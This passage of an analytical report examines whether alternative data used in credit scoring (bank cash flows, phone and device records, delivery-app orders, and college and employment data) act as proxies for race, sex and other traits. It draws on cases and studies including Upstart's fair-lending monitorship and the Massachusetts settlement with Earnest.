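FinRegLab's *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), one of the first independent studies of lenders that already used bank data, found that cash-flow variables and scores predicted default at different kinds of lenders. The data came from six firms, which FinRegLab's *Cash Flow Data in Credit Underwriting* lists as Accion, Brigit, Kabbage, LendUp, Oportun and Petal. The data covered more than 400,000 loans, according to Flourish Ventures' *A Historic US Policy Shift Reflects the Promise of Reglabs*. FinRegLab hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to help design and run the analysis.

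In the study, these data also seemed to predict about equally well for borrowers who probably belonged to different demographic groups. This is reassuring about accuracy, but it doesn't rule out proxies, because a score can rank people equally well within two groups and still give nearly everyone in one of them a worse score than they deserve.

FinRegLab (2025) later studied more than 38,000 small-business loans from two fintech lenders. Bank data improved predictions most for owners with low credit scores, especially those with young businesses. This supports the view that bank data help most when credit files are least informative.

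FinRegLab's funders have a stake in the subject. Flourish, which paid for the 2019 work, invests in fintech companies, and JPMorgan Chase and Capital One supported the study by Zhao and Cochran. Even so, that study includes results unfavorable to bank data.

Its results by race are mostly neutral. The table shows the share of each group that a cautious lender would approve if it accepted only people with a predicted default risk of 3% or less. The last column is the adverse impact ratio, calculated from Zhao and Cochran's figures as the approval rate for Black and Hispanic borrowers divided by the rate for white borrowers. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

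| Model and data | Black and Hispanic | White | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit bureau data | 56.7% | 69.0% | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression, bureau and bank data | 56.7% | 69.6% | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression, bank data only | 61.2% | 71.4% | 0.86 |
| Machine learning, credit bureau data | 60.2% | 71.5% | 0.84 |
| Machine learning, bureau and bank data | 60.7% | 71.9% | 0.84 |
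| Machine learning, bank data only | 61.4% | 71.8% | 0.85 |

Adding bank data to credit bureau data hardly changed the gap. If the models inferred race from account data, the effect on approvals was either small or offset by better information about individuals.

Bank data alone produced the highest ratios, but this is weak evidence that they are fairer. The bank-only models were much worse at ranking borrowers, and a model that can't tell people apart well tends to treat groups more alike. The bank-only models were also less accurate for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for white borrowers, with logistic regression AUCs of 0.761 and 0.790. Knowing how many future defaulters these models approved would help, but the study's appendix repeats another model's figures in that column.

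Income made a bigger difference. At the 3% cutoff, adding bank data to a credit score in a logistic regression lowered the approval rate for low-to-moderate-income borrowers from 41.4% to 38.2% and raised the rate for better-off borrowers from 69.7% to 71.5%. At a 7% cutoff, which a subprime lender might use, the approval rate for the lower-income group fell from 63.5% to 59.4%.

Zhao and Cochran point out that the model then approved fewer people who went on to default. At the 7% cutoff, the share of lower-income defaulters it approved fell from 22.7% to 16.5%. But few lower-income borrowers default. Even if one in ten did, twice the rate in the sample, avoided defaults would account for only about 0.6 points of the 4.2-point fall in approvals, so most of the net loss fell on people who repaid.

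Part of the explanation may be that Zhao and Cochran defined the income groups by the money flowing into people's accounts, which was also in the models' data. Some borrowers may have linked only one of their accounts and so looked poorer than they were. Income isn't a protected characteristic, but groups with lower average incomes would probably lose approvals too.

Adding bank data to the credit score helped other borrowers. Among people with recent serious credit problems, it raised approvals at the 3% cutoff from 9.6% to 11.1%. A healthy bank account can show that someone has recovered from a bad year that still lowers their credit score.

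These are simulations, and Zhao and Cochran didn't run all the compliance tests that lenders normally run before using a model. They also excluded 31% of the people in the original data because their records didn't include at least six months from a main current account. People who rely on cash or spread their money across several accounts may be overrepresented in that group, so the results could miss some of the borrowers for whom bank data work least well.

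### Models that form their own variables

In all of these studies, people decided what to measure, such as the number of days with an overdraft, and wrote the rules for measuring it, such as what counts as a recurring payment. Machine learning can combine these variables in ways nobody planned, but the lender still has a list of them. If the lender decides that donations to places of worship shouldn't affect credit, it can remove that category.

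A sequence model works directly from the individual events. Many are transformers, the type of model behind modern chatbots. A transformer turns each event into a list of numbers that represents details such as its date, amount and description. It then adjusts each list based on the other events, using weights it learned in training, and repeats this several times before predicting risk. The intermediate numbers replace hand-made variables, but they have no names, and any single number may not correspond to a category such as "donations".

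A sequence model can use the order and timing of payments. Suppose two people each missed two payments in the past two years. One missed them 22 and 21 months ago and has paid on time ever since, while the other missed the last two. A count of missed payments would be the same for both. An analyst could add a variable for the time since the last missed payment, as Zhao and Cochran did for overdrafts, but a sequence model can find such patterns without anyone specifying them first.

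Even if the lender hides the names of payees, a model can find proxies in the dates and amounts of transactions. An observant Jewish borrower, for example, may make no card payments on Saturdays. A model given transaction dates could pick up this pattern if it correlated with default in the training data, even though no analyst would have listed it as a variable. This risk is plausible but undocumented. To check for it, a tester would have to measure how well the model's internal numbers predict religion, using borrowers whose religion is known.

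Affirm, a US company that offers instalment loans at online and shop checkouts, now uses a transformer to make lending decisions. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that the model learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history. Affirm has used it to approve eligible people whom its older models declined, including some with no FICO score.

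Events in a credit history, such as opening an account or missing a payment, reveal much less about a person's private life than a list of their purchases does. In January 2026, Affirm also began to consider account balances and cash-flow trends for Affirm Card users who had linked a bank account or held an Affirm Money Account, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Adds Account Balances and Cash Flow Trends to Underwriting*. Balances and trends are among the least revealing kinds of bank data, and using them reveals less than feeding every transaction into a transformer would.

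The extra approvals help the people who got them, but they don't show whether the new model is fair. Suppose an old model approved 60% of one group and 70% of another, and a new one approves 63% and 77%. Both groups get more approvals, but the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.86 to 0.82. To detect that, an outsider would need each group's approval rates under both models. They would also need default rates by group to know whether the new approvals were sound.

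## What do phones, devices and online behaviour reveal about borrowers?

Lenders can't use bank data to assess people who have no bank account. In Mexico only 37% of people have one, as Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) report in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*. Many people without an account have a phone, and when they use it to apply for a loan, the lender learns the type of phone, their email provider and the time of day. With permission, the lender may also obtain call records, text messages or orders placed through an app.

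Most of these data don't describe a person's finances directly, so they can be linked with repayment only through other things, such as income, habits or family life. Sex, age and disability can also affect these things.

### A German online shop

In an early and influential study, *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) tested whether digital footprints could predict which customers of a German online shop would default. They used more than 250,000 observations. The variables included the customer's device, operating system and email provider, the time of purchase, and whether the customer had entered an invalid email address.

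These simple variables held at least as much information about default as a credit bureau score. They also worked about equally well for customers whom the bureau couldn't score. According to Chioda and colleagues, 94% of the sample had a bureau score, so the second finding rests on the other 6%, roughly 15,000 observations. Footprints and bureau scores together gave an AUC of 0.734 on data held back from training. The published version of *On the Rise of FinTechs* concludes that a footprint complements bureau data and doesn't replace it.

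Such links have plausible explanations. A customer with an expensive phone probably has more money. An order at 3 a.m. might be an impulse purchase, but it might also come from a nurse on a night shift. Most nurses are women, so the time of an order could partly stand in for sex.

Phone type alone doesn't identify a person's sex very well. Among the Mexican borrowers whom Chioda and colleagues studied, 42% of women and 34% of men used an Apple device. In a pool with equal numbers of each, guessing "woman" for Apple users and "man" for everyone else would be right 54% of the time. Phones can be better clues to income, as the US survey data on iPhones showed. A high AUC can't show whether a device variable predicts default only through group membership, as the phone did in the invented example.

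### Call records

A phone company's records show whom a subscriber called or texted, when and for how long, but not what they said. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment*, Daniel Björkegren and Darrell Grissen used these records and phone-bill payments to predict who would repay airtime credit in a middle-income South American country. Chioda and colleagues, who compared more than 20 credit-scoring studies, report an overall AUC of 0.711 for this study.

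Phone data alone reached 0.719 for the 15% of borrowers who had no credit file, while phone data and credit files together reached 0.708 for the other 85%. Among people who had received this credit, phone data therefore ranked those without a credit file about as well as the two sources together ranked the rest.

Later results were less consistent. In India, Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2023) used call logs, other phone data and bank statements, and reached 0.738 for borrowers with a credit history but only 0.674 for those without. In China, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2024) combined call and app data with credit scores and reached 0.607. We can't tell from these figures which data are best, because some groups of borrowers are easier to rank than others.

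### A delivery app in Mexico

Chioda and colleagues studied the records of 123,042 credit card holders who had no conventional credit score and whose average age was 25. Their cards came from RappiCard, a joint venture between a Mexican bank and the delivery company Rappi, which had approved their applications using simple rules. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on 80% of the records to predict who would fall more than 60 days behind on their payments, and tested it on the rest.

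They then retrained the model several times, leaving out one source of data each time.

| Data left out | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.752 |
| Device, email provider and other user details | 0.709 |
| Orders placed through the delivery app | 0.724 |
| Area-based bureau score and any short credit history | 0.736 |
| Score that phone-data firms sell to lenders | 0.743 |
| Census data on the applicant's area | 0.752 |

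A source may be informative even if removing it causes only a small drop, since the remaining data may contain the same information. The drop in the second row overstates what devices and email addresses contribute, because Chioda and colleagues included the applicant's sex among the user details.

The orders list each item, its price and whether the customer paid in cash. This makes them closer than a bank statement to the detailed shopping data that Bertrand and Kamenica used to predict race. About 3% of orders came from pharmacies, and such an order could reveal a pregnancy or an illness.

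An app, like a credit bureau, can have little data on some people. The model predicted less well for customers with few orders, with an AUC of 0.707 for those with two orders or fewer and 0.777 for those with at least 27. Women in this sample had placed slightly more orders than men, so the weaker predictions didn't mainly affect women.

The case for using these data depends partly on what lenders would use instead. For people it can't score in the usual way, Mexico's credit bureau offers a "no-hit" score based on public records about the area where they live, including its economy, safety and use of credit. These scores range from 463 to 735, but half of the cardholders scored between 631 and 648. Without phone or app data, which can at least distinguish between neighbours, a lender would have to refuse these applicants, use rules of thumb as RappiCard did, or judge them largely by where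 they live.

### When the record belongs to someone else

Lenders usually assume that a phone's history describes the person applying. Singhal and ElShazly warn that creditworthy women who share phones can get low scores, but don't measure how often this happens.

Eshandi, the Zambian lender, treats school-fee payments as a good sign and frequent betting as a bad one. If a woman shares a handset and a mobile-money account with her adult son, his football bets would count against her. If her husband pays the school fees from his own account, the payments would improve only his score, as with the electricity bill in the earlier example.

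SIM cards can cause similar errors. In some families one person registers everyone's card, so another member could use the same number for ten years and have no history under their own name. A woman who changes her number to escape an abusive partner loses the benefit of her old SIM's age.

Phone companies also reassign unused numbers to new customers. In *Risk, Data, Alignment*, a study of credit-scoring firms in Nairobi by Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), an engineering manager described a number that six or seven people might have held, most of whom had used it to take out digital loans. A lender that identifies borrowers by phone number could attribute those loans to the newest holder.

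An employee of one start-up, which the researchers call Moonshot, said it would look "weird" if 20 loan applications came from one device in ten days under four phone numbers. The applications could come from a fraudster or from several neighbours who share a smartphone, and a fraud rule can't distinguish these cases without more information.

A cheap phone can exclude its owner even earlier. If it can't run the lender's app, the owner never applies, and the lender has no record of a refusal to investigate. A prepaid customer who buys a little airtime whenever she has cash may spend as much in a month as one who buys it all on payday, but her purchases will look less regular.

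The way people fill in a form can affect their score. Vexi, a Mexican credit card company, counts how often applicants press backspace when entering sensitive information such as their income. According to Singhal and ElShazly, women tended to type more deliberately and consistently, which correlated with better repayment. Typing can therefore stand in for sex to some extent, although they give no figure for how much.

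It probably carries information about age and disability too. Someone with a hand tremor or dyslexia may make many corrections, and an older person using an unfamiliar phone may too. The self-employed hairdresser in the earlier example might also make many, because she would have to work out an average to enter a monthly income. A lender that treated her corrections as a sign of dishonesty would penalise her for trying to be accurate.

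### Reading text messages in Nairobi

Safaricom, Kenya's dominant phone company, runs the mobile-money service M-Pesa. It has been reluctant to share customer records with rival lenders, but M-Pesa users get a text message after every transaction. An app with permission to read their messages can therefore reconstruct much of their financial history.

Mwesigwa and colleagues studied four start-ups between February and November 2025 and interviewed 30 people who worked in lending, data science, regulation and related fields. Many interviewees considered text messages the best source of data. A product manager at a bank conceded that the reconstructed records were not completely accurate.

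Software can extract the amount and date from a message fairly easily, but someone has to decide what the payment means. One Moonshot employee spent four hours reading transaction messages in a co-working space to learn how people earned, spent, saved and bet. Another participant's team labelled 50,000 messages for a Silicon Valley start-up that wanted to lend in Kenya. The start-up's labels included amounts, names and utilities, and the team used its local knowledge to suggest adding sports betting and food.

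Such choices determine which differences a model can easily learn. Without a label for savings group contributions, for example, the payments could look like ordinary transfers to a friend. In Kenya, most people without credit bureau records belong to groups such as young people and rural women. Annotators in Nairobi may not recognise all the ways rural women manage money.

Moonshot's first model led to costly mistakes because the records left out important information about borrowers. The model used a few simple measures, such as the total money that had passed through a person's accounts in six months. The staff expected people with large cash flows to repay loans of 500 shillings (about $4), but only around 20% did. The Moonshot employee thought these customers didn't mind small penalties and were juggling loans from five or six lenders. Moonshot later used surveys and focus groups to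 learn more about how borrowers behave.

This is one employee's recollection, and the explanation is partly a guess. But borrowers could probably have told Moonshot how they choose which lender to pay first, and asking them would have cost less than the unpaid loans.

Mwesigwa and colleagues cite an unpublished report for the World Bank and the International Finance Corporation, which estimated that credit bureau data covered 40% of Kenya's small businesses and that alternative data could raise coverage to 75%. But a loan doesn't always help the borrower. Critics have accused Kenyan fintechs of charging more than 100% a year and shaming people who fall behind, and default rates on digital loans have reached 40%.

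The messages also reveal much more than a lender needs to know. The head of one start-up said its customer profiles showed whether people gambled and where they ate, and suggested that the data could also be useful in healthcare.

### Did device data widen the gaps in Spain?

Ethnographers can show how errors arise, but not how much each kind of data affects different groups. Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023) could measure this in *Fair Models in Credit* because they knew the sex, age and family status of 129,457 borrowers at a Spanish fintech. The loans were for up to €700, and 35% of borrowers defaulted.

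Kim and colleagues trained four models without using these personal traits. The first used application and credit bureau data. The second added details of the applicant's browser and device, such as language and screen resolution. The third added bank transactions instead. The fourth used all three kinds of data. The table gives the differences in predicted approval rates, in percentage points, calculated from their results. A positive number means the first group had the higher predicted approval rate.

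| Comparison | Application and bureau data | With device data | With bank data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +6.2 | +5.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| Under 25 and older | −2.8 | −3.8 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Divorced and married | −12.1 | −11.3 | −8.1 | −8.2 |
| Single parents and others | −3.0 | −3.1 | −3.7 | −3.3 |

Device data changed these gaps by one point at most. Bank data had larger effects, removing most of women's advantage and reducing the gap between divorced and married people.

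This is reassuring about browsers and screens, but it doesn't test a whole digital footprint, because the application data already included 23 variables based on email addresses and six based on the application date. If these acted as proxies, their effect would appear in every column.

The approvals are also predictions about people who had already received loans, so they did not affect who got credit. Among the people the model with all the data would have approved, the share who repaid was 1.6 percentage points lower for women than for men.

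When Kim and colleagues combined traits, they found larger gaps that a lender checking age alone would have missed. They compared groups' approval rates separately among people who had repaid and people who had defaulted, then averaged the two differences. By this measure, borrowers under 25 did slightly better than older ones overall. But those with one or two children did 12.1 points worse than older borrowers with the same number of children, and married borrowers under 25 did 15.1 points worse than older married ones.

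Young borrowers with one or two children repaid less often, at 52%, which may explain part of their gap. But those who repaid would still have found it harder to get a loan than older parents who repaid. This comparison used the model with all the data, so it doesn't show whether phones, bank records or something else caused the difference.

### Separate models for women and men

Chioda and colleagues tried to improve women's access to credit by openly using information about sex. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, helped to fund the work. In *Equitable AI Challenge* (2024), their summary for the agency, they argue that a model trained on both sexes together can miss differences in how women and men behave. For example, if paying for deliveries in cash were a sign of risk among men but not women, a model trained mostly on men might penalise everyone who pays in cash.

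A pooled model can learn such exceptions if it has a column for sex, as RappiCard's did, but it may not learn them all. Chioda and colleagues therefore trained one model on women and another on men, using the same kinds of data. They assumed that the lender would approve anyone with a predicted default risk of 20% or less.

| Result on the test data | Pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
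| Women approved | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Men approved | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| AUC, everyone | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| AUC, women | 0.744 | 0.740 |
| Default rate among those approved | 9.8% | 10.2% |

Chioda and colleagues conclude that separate models identify low-risk women whom the pooled model would reject, with no meaningful cost to the lender. The separate models clearly approve more women, but it is less clear that the additional borrowers are low-risk. For every 1,000 people in the test data, the separate models approve about 12 more people in total and three or four more defaulters. That implies that more than a quarter of the net additional borrowers defaulted, although the figure is imprecise because of rounding and includes some changes among men.

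The women's model also ranks women slightly less accurately than the pooled model does. Some of the extra approvals may have come from lower predicted risks for women in general rather than better information about individual women. A lender could get a similar result by setting a more generous cutoff for women, which outsiders could see and debate more easily.

Everyone in this test had already passed RappiCard's own rules, so the results may not hold for new applicants. The company planned to check this by giving cards to a random sample of people the new model would reject. Mexico, unlike the United States, lets lenders use sex in scoring.

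CGAP, an organisation that works on financial inclusion, makes another argument for treating the sexes separately in its guide *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024). Women who receive loans are less risky, on average, than men who do, and CGAP infers from this that women face a higher bar for approval. But the same difference could arise if everyone faced the same bar. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a risk below 20%, and most women who apply have a 5% risk while most men have a 15% risk. The women it accepts will be safer on average. To detect a higher bar, the lender would have to compare women and men who only just qualified.

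A trial in the Dominican Republic may provide better evidence about real lending. According to IPA's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model*, 19,000 customers gave permission for the use of their call records, and the trial included 1,928 women who applied for a digital loan. Singhal and ElShazly described an evaluation there as still under way in 2026.

They also report that women in Zambia scored 0.0006 higher than men on Eshandi's model, on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjustment for age and location. With about 326,000 borrowers, even a gap that small can be statistically significant, but it would hardly ever affect a decision at Eshandi's cutoff of 0.9. However, 25% of women took four or more loans, compared with 22% of men.

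### How much phone data does a lender need?

Mistakes in these models can spread beyond a single lender, because about 60% of the firms that Singhal and ElShazly mapped sell software for scoring, lending or related tasks to other institutions. One firm they interviewed admitted that it hadn't yet formally checked for unfairness between women and men. Kaleidofin, an Indian firm whose borrowers are 97% women, monitors its models for bias by religion and caste.

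India requires digital lenders to get explicit consent for alternative data and bars them from using contact lists and call logs. These rules protect borrowers and the people they call, but they also exclude the kind of data that Björkegren and Grissen used to rank people with no credit history.

Lenders may be able to assess borrowers with less data. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a study by Shema of a large phone company in Rwanda, in which airtime purchases predicted repayment about as well as a much broader set of customer data. Airtime purchases don't reveal whom a person calls or which clinic they visit, but they can still mislead a lender about a man who tops up his parents' phones as well as his own.

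## What happened when lenders scored schooling, jobs and places?

Some lenders also consider where applicants studied, what work they do and where they live. This can help people who have never borrowed. A 23-year-old with a new engineering degree may have no credit history but good prospects of a steady salary. But a lender has to assess the degree by looking at how other people with similar degrees have fared, so its judgment of the applicant depends partly on those people.

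### How colleges, jobs and addresses reveal groups

Americans of different races tend to go to different types of college. *Educational Redlining* (2020), a report by the Student Borrower Protection Center, a US nonprofit that campaigns on student debt, reports that 56% of Latino college students attend a public two-year college, compared with 44% of Black students and 39% of white students. In a pool with equal numbers of Latino and white students, guessing that those at public two-year colleges are Latino and the rest are white would be right 58.5% of the time.

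The name of a borrower's college can reveal much more about the borrower's race than the type of college does. For example, about 89% of students at Howard University are Black. Howard is one of the historically Black colleges and universities, which were founded before 1964 mainly to educate Black Americans.

The law firm Relman Colfax points out that the subjects people study also differ by race and sex. Those subjects lead to different jobs, so a job title can give some information about a person's race and sex. It can reflect family background too. Chi Chi Wu, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, told Congress that people's level of education is most strongly linked to their parents' education.

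Many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so testers use addresses to help estimate applicants' race when they have no better data. When Relman Colfax examined a lender's model for discrimination, it used estimates of race based on each applicant's surname and location. Someone with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group.

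Regulators first objected to lenders' use of the cohort default rate, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college. It is the rate at which the college's former students default on their student loans. If the rate is 15%, a lender that uses it will also mark down the 85% who repay. In 2007 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, compared this practice to redlining. He investigated one large lender and found that similar borrowers could pay interest rates up to six percentage points apart because of the college they attended. In 2014 the FDIC prohibited Sallie Mae Bank from using the cohort default rate.

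### Upstart's early results

Upstart, which launched in 2014, runs a lending platform for banks and other investors. Its model combines ordinary credit data with information about education and employment. People without a credit score could qualify if they had a degree or were studying for one.

In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart a "no-action letter", in which it said it had no present intention of acting against the company under fair lending law. In return, Upstart agreed to report its test results, and the CFPB published a summary of them in 2019. Upstart's model had approved 27% more applicants than a hypothetical traditional model, at interest rates 16% lower on average. The CFPB didn't repeat the analysis.

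Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every group that Upstart tested by race, ethnicity and sex. As with Affirm's extra approvals, the gaps between groups could still have changed. For example, an adverse impact ratio of 0.85 under the traditional model could have fallen as low as 0.81 or risen as high as 0.89.

### One applicant, three colleges

The Student Borrower Protection Center invented a 24-year-old analyst in New York City who earned $50,000 a year, had $5,000 in savings and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. It requested quotes on Upstart's website, changing only the analyst's college. It published the results for three of the colleges: New York University (NYU), Howard, and New Mexico State University, where most students are Hispanic.

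| College | Annual percentage rate | Origination fee | Total repaid over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would pay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. On a three-year loan, the difference was $583.

Upstart replied that the testers had requested 26 quotes over two and a half months, all using one real person's credit report. Both the report and the model had changed in that time, and Upstart said these changes explained about half of the price differences. It added that the Howard graduate had received a better rate than roughly half of the 26 applicants. The testers maintain that the credit score did not change in any relevant way during the period their published results cover. Relman Colfax set out both positions without taking a side.

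Even by Upstart's account, the Howard graduate would still pay roughly $1,750 extra. Upstart also argued that its model had more than 1,500 variables, so no two real applicants would match on all of them. This objection is weak because the comparison holds everything else constant to isolate the effect of the college.

The test is therefore good evidence of proxy use, at least for this applicant, because the college affected the price. It couldn't show that Black borrowers paid more than white borrowers on average, since that would depend on who applies to Upstart and on all the other variables. It also couldn't show whether graduates of the three colleges defaulted at different rates, or what another lender would have charged them. A person with a longer credit history might have seen a smaller difference.

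A second comparison in the same report is less convincing. At average advertised rates, a $10,000 loan from Wells Fargo would cost a community college student $1,134 more than a student at a four-year college. But the bank offered them separate products, with terms of 12 and 15 years, and at the highest advertised rates the student at the four-year college would pay $135 more.

### From test scores to graduates' incomes

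After several senators wrote to Upstart about the test, the company explained that its model used groups of colleges instead of their names. The eight groups covered about 2,700 colleges and were based mainly on the average admission test scores of incoming students. More than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half.

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, joined the testers in objecting. They argued that racial gaps in these scores don't reflect academic merit, and that the scores have almost no relationship with later results such as graduation rates. A lender that ranked colleges by these scores would carry the racial gap into its loan prices.

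Upstart stopped using test scores in 2020 and began grouping colleges by their graduates' average income. Income is more directly linked to repayment, but it also differs by race, so Upstart added an adjustment for what it calls minority-serving institutions. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its type. The model would treat it like a college in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

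The adjustment doesn't help everyone it might be expected to. Upstart counts a college as minority-serving only if at least 80% of its students are from the same racial group. Howard meets that threshold, but New Mexico State, where about 59% of students are Hispanic, does not. Upstart said the lower thresholds in federal law would have covered too many colleges, including much of the University of California. The adjustment also wouldn't help a Black graduate of a mostly white college whose graduates have low incomes.

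Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so it couldn't say how much the changes affected the results, if at all.

### Three years with a monitor

In December 2020 Upstart and its two critics appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. For the first quarter of 2021, Relman Colfax found that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, its threshold for investigating a gap. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Hispanic applicants, Asian applicants and people aged 62 or over did better than their comparison groups.

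The firm treated the exact ratios as confidential and didn't publish them. It also found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but these gaps were below its threshold. The gaps in approvals and interest rates are connected because Upstart's partner banks set their own maximum rates, and a bank with a low maximum will refuse people whom another bank would accept at a higher rate.

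The gap in approvals for Black applicants was still there a year later. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) described two alternative models that used different combinations of Upstart's existing variables and would have narrowed the gap.

| Estimated effect, compared with Upstart's model | Milder alternative | Stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
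| Number of loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's model predicts every loan correctly, which puts any alternative at a disadvantage. In a separate check, the milder alternative was as good as Upstart's model at identifying people who would default. Relman Colfax would probably have recommended it, but Upstart had replaced the model before the analysis was finished.

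Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) records that Upstart adopted nearly all of the firm's recommendations but rejected its rule for how much measured accuracy a lender should give up for a less discriminatory alternative. Upstart argued that its business depends on investors who care about small differences in accuracy, and the monitorship ended without agreement on the rule.

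The monitorship also ended without answering the original question about colleges. The public reports don't show how much education data contributed to the gap, and most of the model's variables came from ordinary credit files. In a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart blamed "decades of racial inequities, including credit scores". That explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the monitorship can check it.

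Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, sex, national origin or age, although some variables, such as the year of an applicant's most recent degree, were good predictors of whether the applicant was 62 or older. The firm couldn't test the combinations that the model forms internally, so it could have missed a complex proxy like the former boys' school in the earlier example.

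Upstart also proposed to use location in borrowers' favour. It would have identified applicants from disadvantaged groups by census tract, a small area used in the US census, and offered them lower rates. US law allows such programmes under certain conditions. The monitor and the two critics declined to take part and gave no view on the plan's merits.

### Earnest and the cohort default rate

The cohort default rate was also an issue in a 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and Earnest Operations, a student loan company. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which records the settlement, Earnest used the rate in its model for refinancing student loans until September 2017. Staff chose the model's variables and weights using their own judgment of what would predict default. The office alleged that the rate made Black and Hispanic applicants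 more likely than white applicants to lose points, which affected both approvals and loan terms.

The office also alleged that, until 2018, underwriters could override the model and had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. They could, for example, offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the model recommended a higher rate. According to the office, Earnest also designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. A model built that way predicts whom staff would favour rather than who will repay.

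Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who had neither US citizenship nor a green card (permanent residency), without considering whether they could repay. The office said this risked discrimination based on national origin.

Applicants couldn't easily have discovered that their college had affected the decision. When Earnest's staff refused a loan, they picked the reasons from a menu that at times left out some of the education variables in the model. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. A graduate refused partly because of their college could therefore receive a letter giving a different reason.

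Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the cohort default rate and a variable that ranked colleges. It must also end the immigration rule if still in use, test its models and automatic rules for discrimination every year, give accurate reasons for refusals, and report to the attorney general. The company denied the allegations and said it had not broken any law. No court examined the evidence, and the settlement doesn't say how many people lost points or how much more they paid.

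### Lenddo and borrowers' friends

The settlement also bars Earnest from asking loan applicants for access to their social media accounts. Lenddo, based in the Philippines, built its business on this kind of data. According to ITU's *The Digital Financial Services (DFS) Ecosystem*, the company started in 2011 and made nearly 16,000 small loans. In 2014 it switched from lending to selling scores to banks, phone companies and credit card issuers. Its model used more than 17,000 variables, including data from social media, browsers, emails and text messages.

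Applicants could name Facebook friends as references. If they then failed to repay, their friends also became less creditworthy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why your Facebook profile may be more important than your credit score*. Traditional microfinance lenders similarly make groups of borrowers accountable for each other's loans. This may encourage people to repay, but someone who has never missed a payment can lose access to credit because a friend's shop failed.

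Friends' records also help predict a person's group, because people tend to befriend others like themselves. Suppose that 10% of one group and 20% of another default, and that everyone has 100 friends, 80 of them from their own group. On average, a person in the first group will have 12 friends who default and a person in the second will have 18, even if both people always repay their own loans. If friends default independently of each other, guessing someone's group by whether more or fewer than 15 of their friends defaulted would be right about 80% of the time, as often as guessing from the phone in the earlier example. These numbers are invented, so they don't show how large the effect was at Lenddo.

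### Borrowers who gained from the same kinds of data

Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022), in *Invisible Primes*, studied a large US fintech platform that used education and employment data. They compared its decisions with those of a traditional model used as a benchmark in reports to regulators. The traditional model would have been 70% more likely to refuse applicants, and would have charged more to people with low credit scores.

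The later journal version of *Invisible Primes* reports that the platform approved 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models would reject. The people who gained most had short credit histories and low scores but a low risk of default. Their gains came mainly from the alternative data and partly from more sophisticated modelling. Zhao and Cochran found the opposite when they added bank data to credit bureau files, perhaps because few people in their sample had thin files.

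Carmichael, who wrote the study with Di Maggio and another university researcher, worked at Upstart, which closely matches the study's description of the platform. Upstart had an interest in a favourable result.

Evidence from another lender, LendingClub, points the same way, though less directly. Jagtiani and Lemieux (2019), in *The roles of alternative data and machine learning in fintech lending*, studied the risk grades that this online platform gave its loans. The correlation between these grades and borrowers' FICO scores fell from about 80% for loans made in 2007 to about 35% for those made in 2014 and 2015. If the relationship was a straight line, FICO scores accounted for about 64% of the variation in grades at first and about 12% later.

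Jagtiani and Lemieux attribute the falling correlation between FICO scores and loan grades to growing use of data that the scores don't capture. As the correlation weakened, people with poor scores became more likely to get good grades, and people with good scores became more likely to get bad ones. The correlation doesn't show which data made the difference, or whether the people who moved up belonged to different groups from those who moved down.

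These benefits are compatible with the Student Borrower Protection Center's results. A traditional lender might refuse a Howard graduate with no credit score, while Upstart might offer her a loan at 21%, or at 16% if she had gone to NYU. Upstart would then be giving her access to credit but charging her more because of her college. The Center made a similar point about the CFPB's 2019 figures, which compared Upstart with a hypothetical lender and so couldn't isolate the effect of education data on Upstart's own customers.

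It is still unclear how much of the benefit depends on the particular college. *Invisible Primes* attributes the benefit to alternative data as a whole, which includes both employment and education. If most of the benefit comes from knowing that someone has a degree and a steady job, a lender could approve many of the same people without ranking their colleges.

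## What does the law now require of lenders?

In 2020, when critics objected to Upstart's use of college data, a US lender could break federal lending rules without meaning to discriminate. Since 21 July 2026, the federal rules that cover most loans have prohibited only intentional discrimination. Home loans are an exception, and some states and the European Union have stricter rules.

### The CFPB's April 2026 rule

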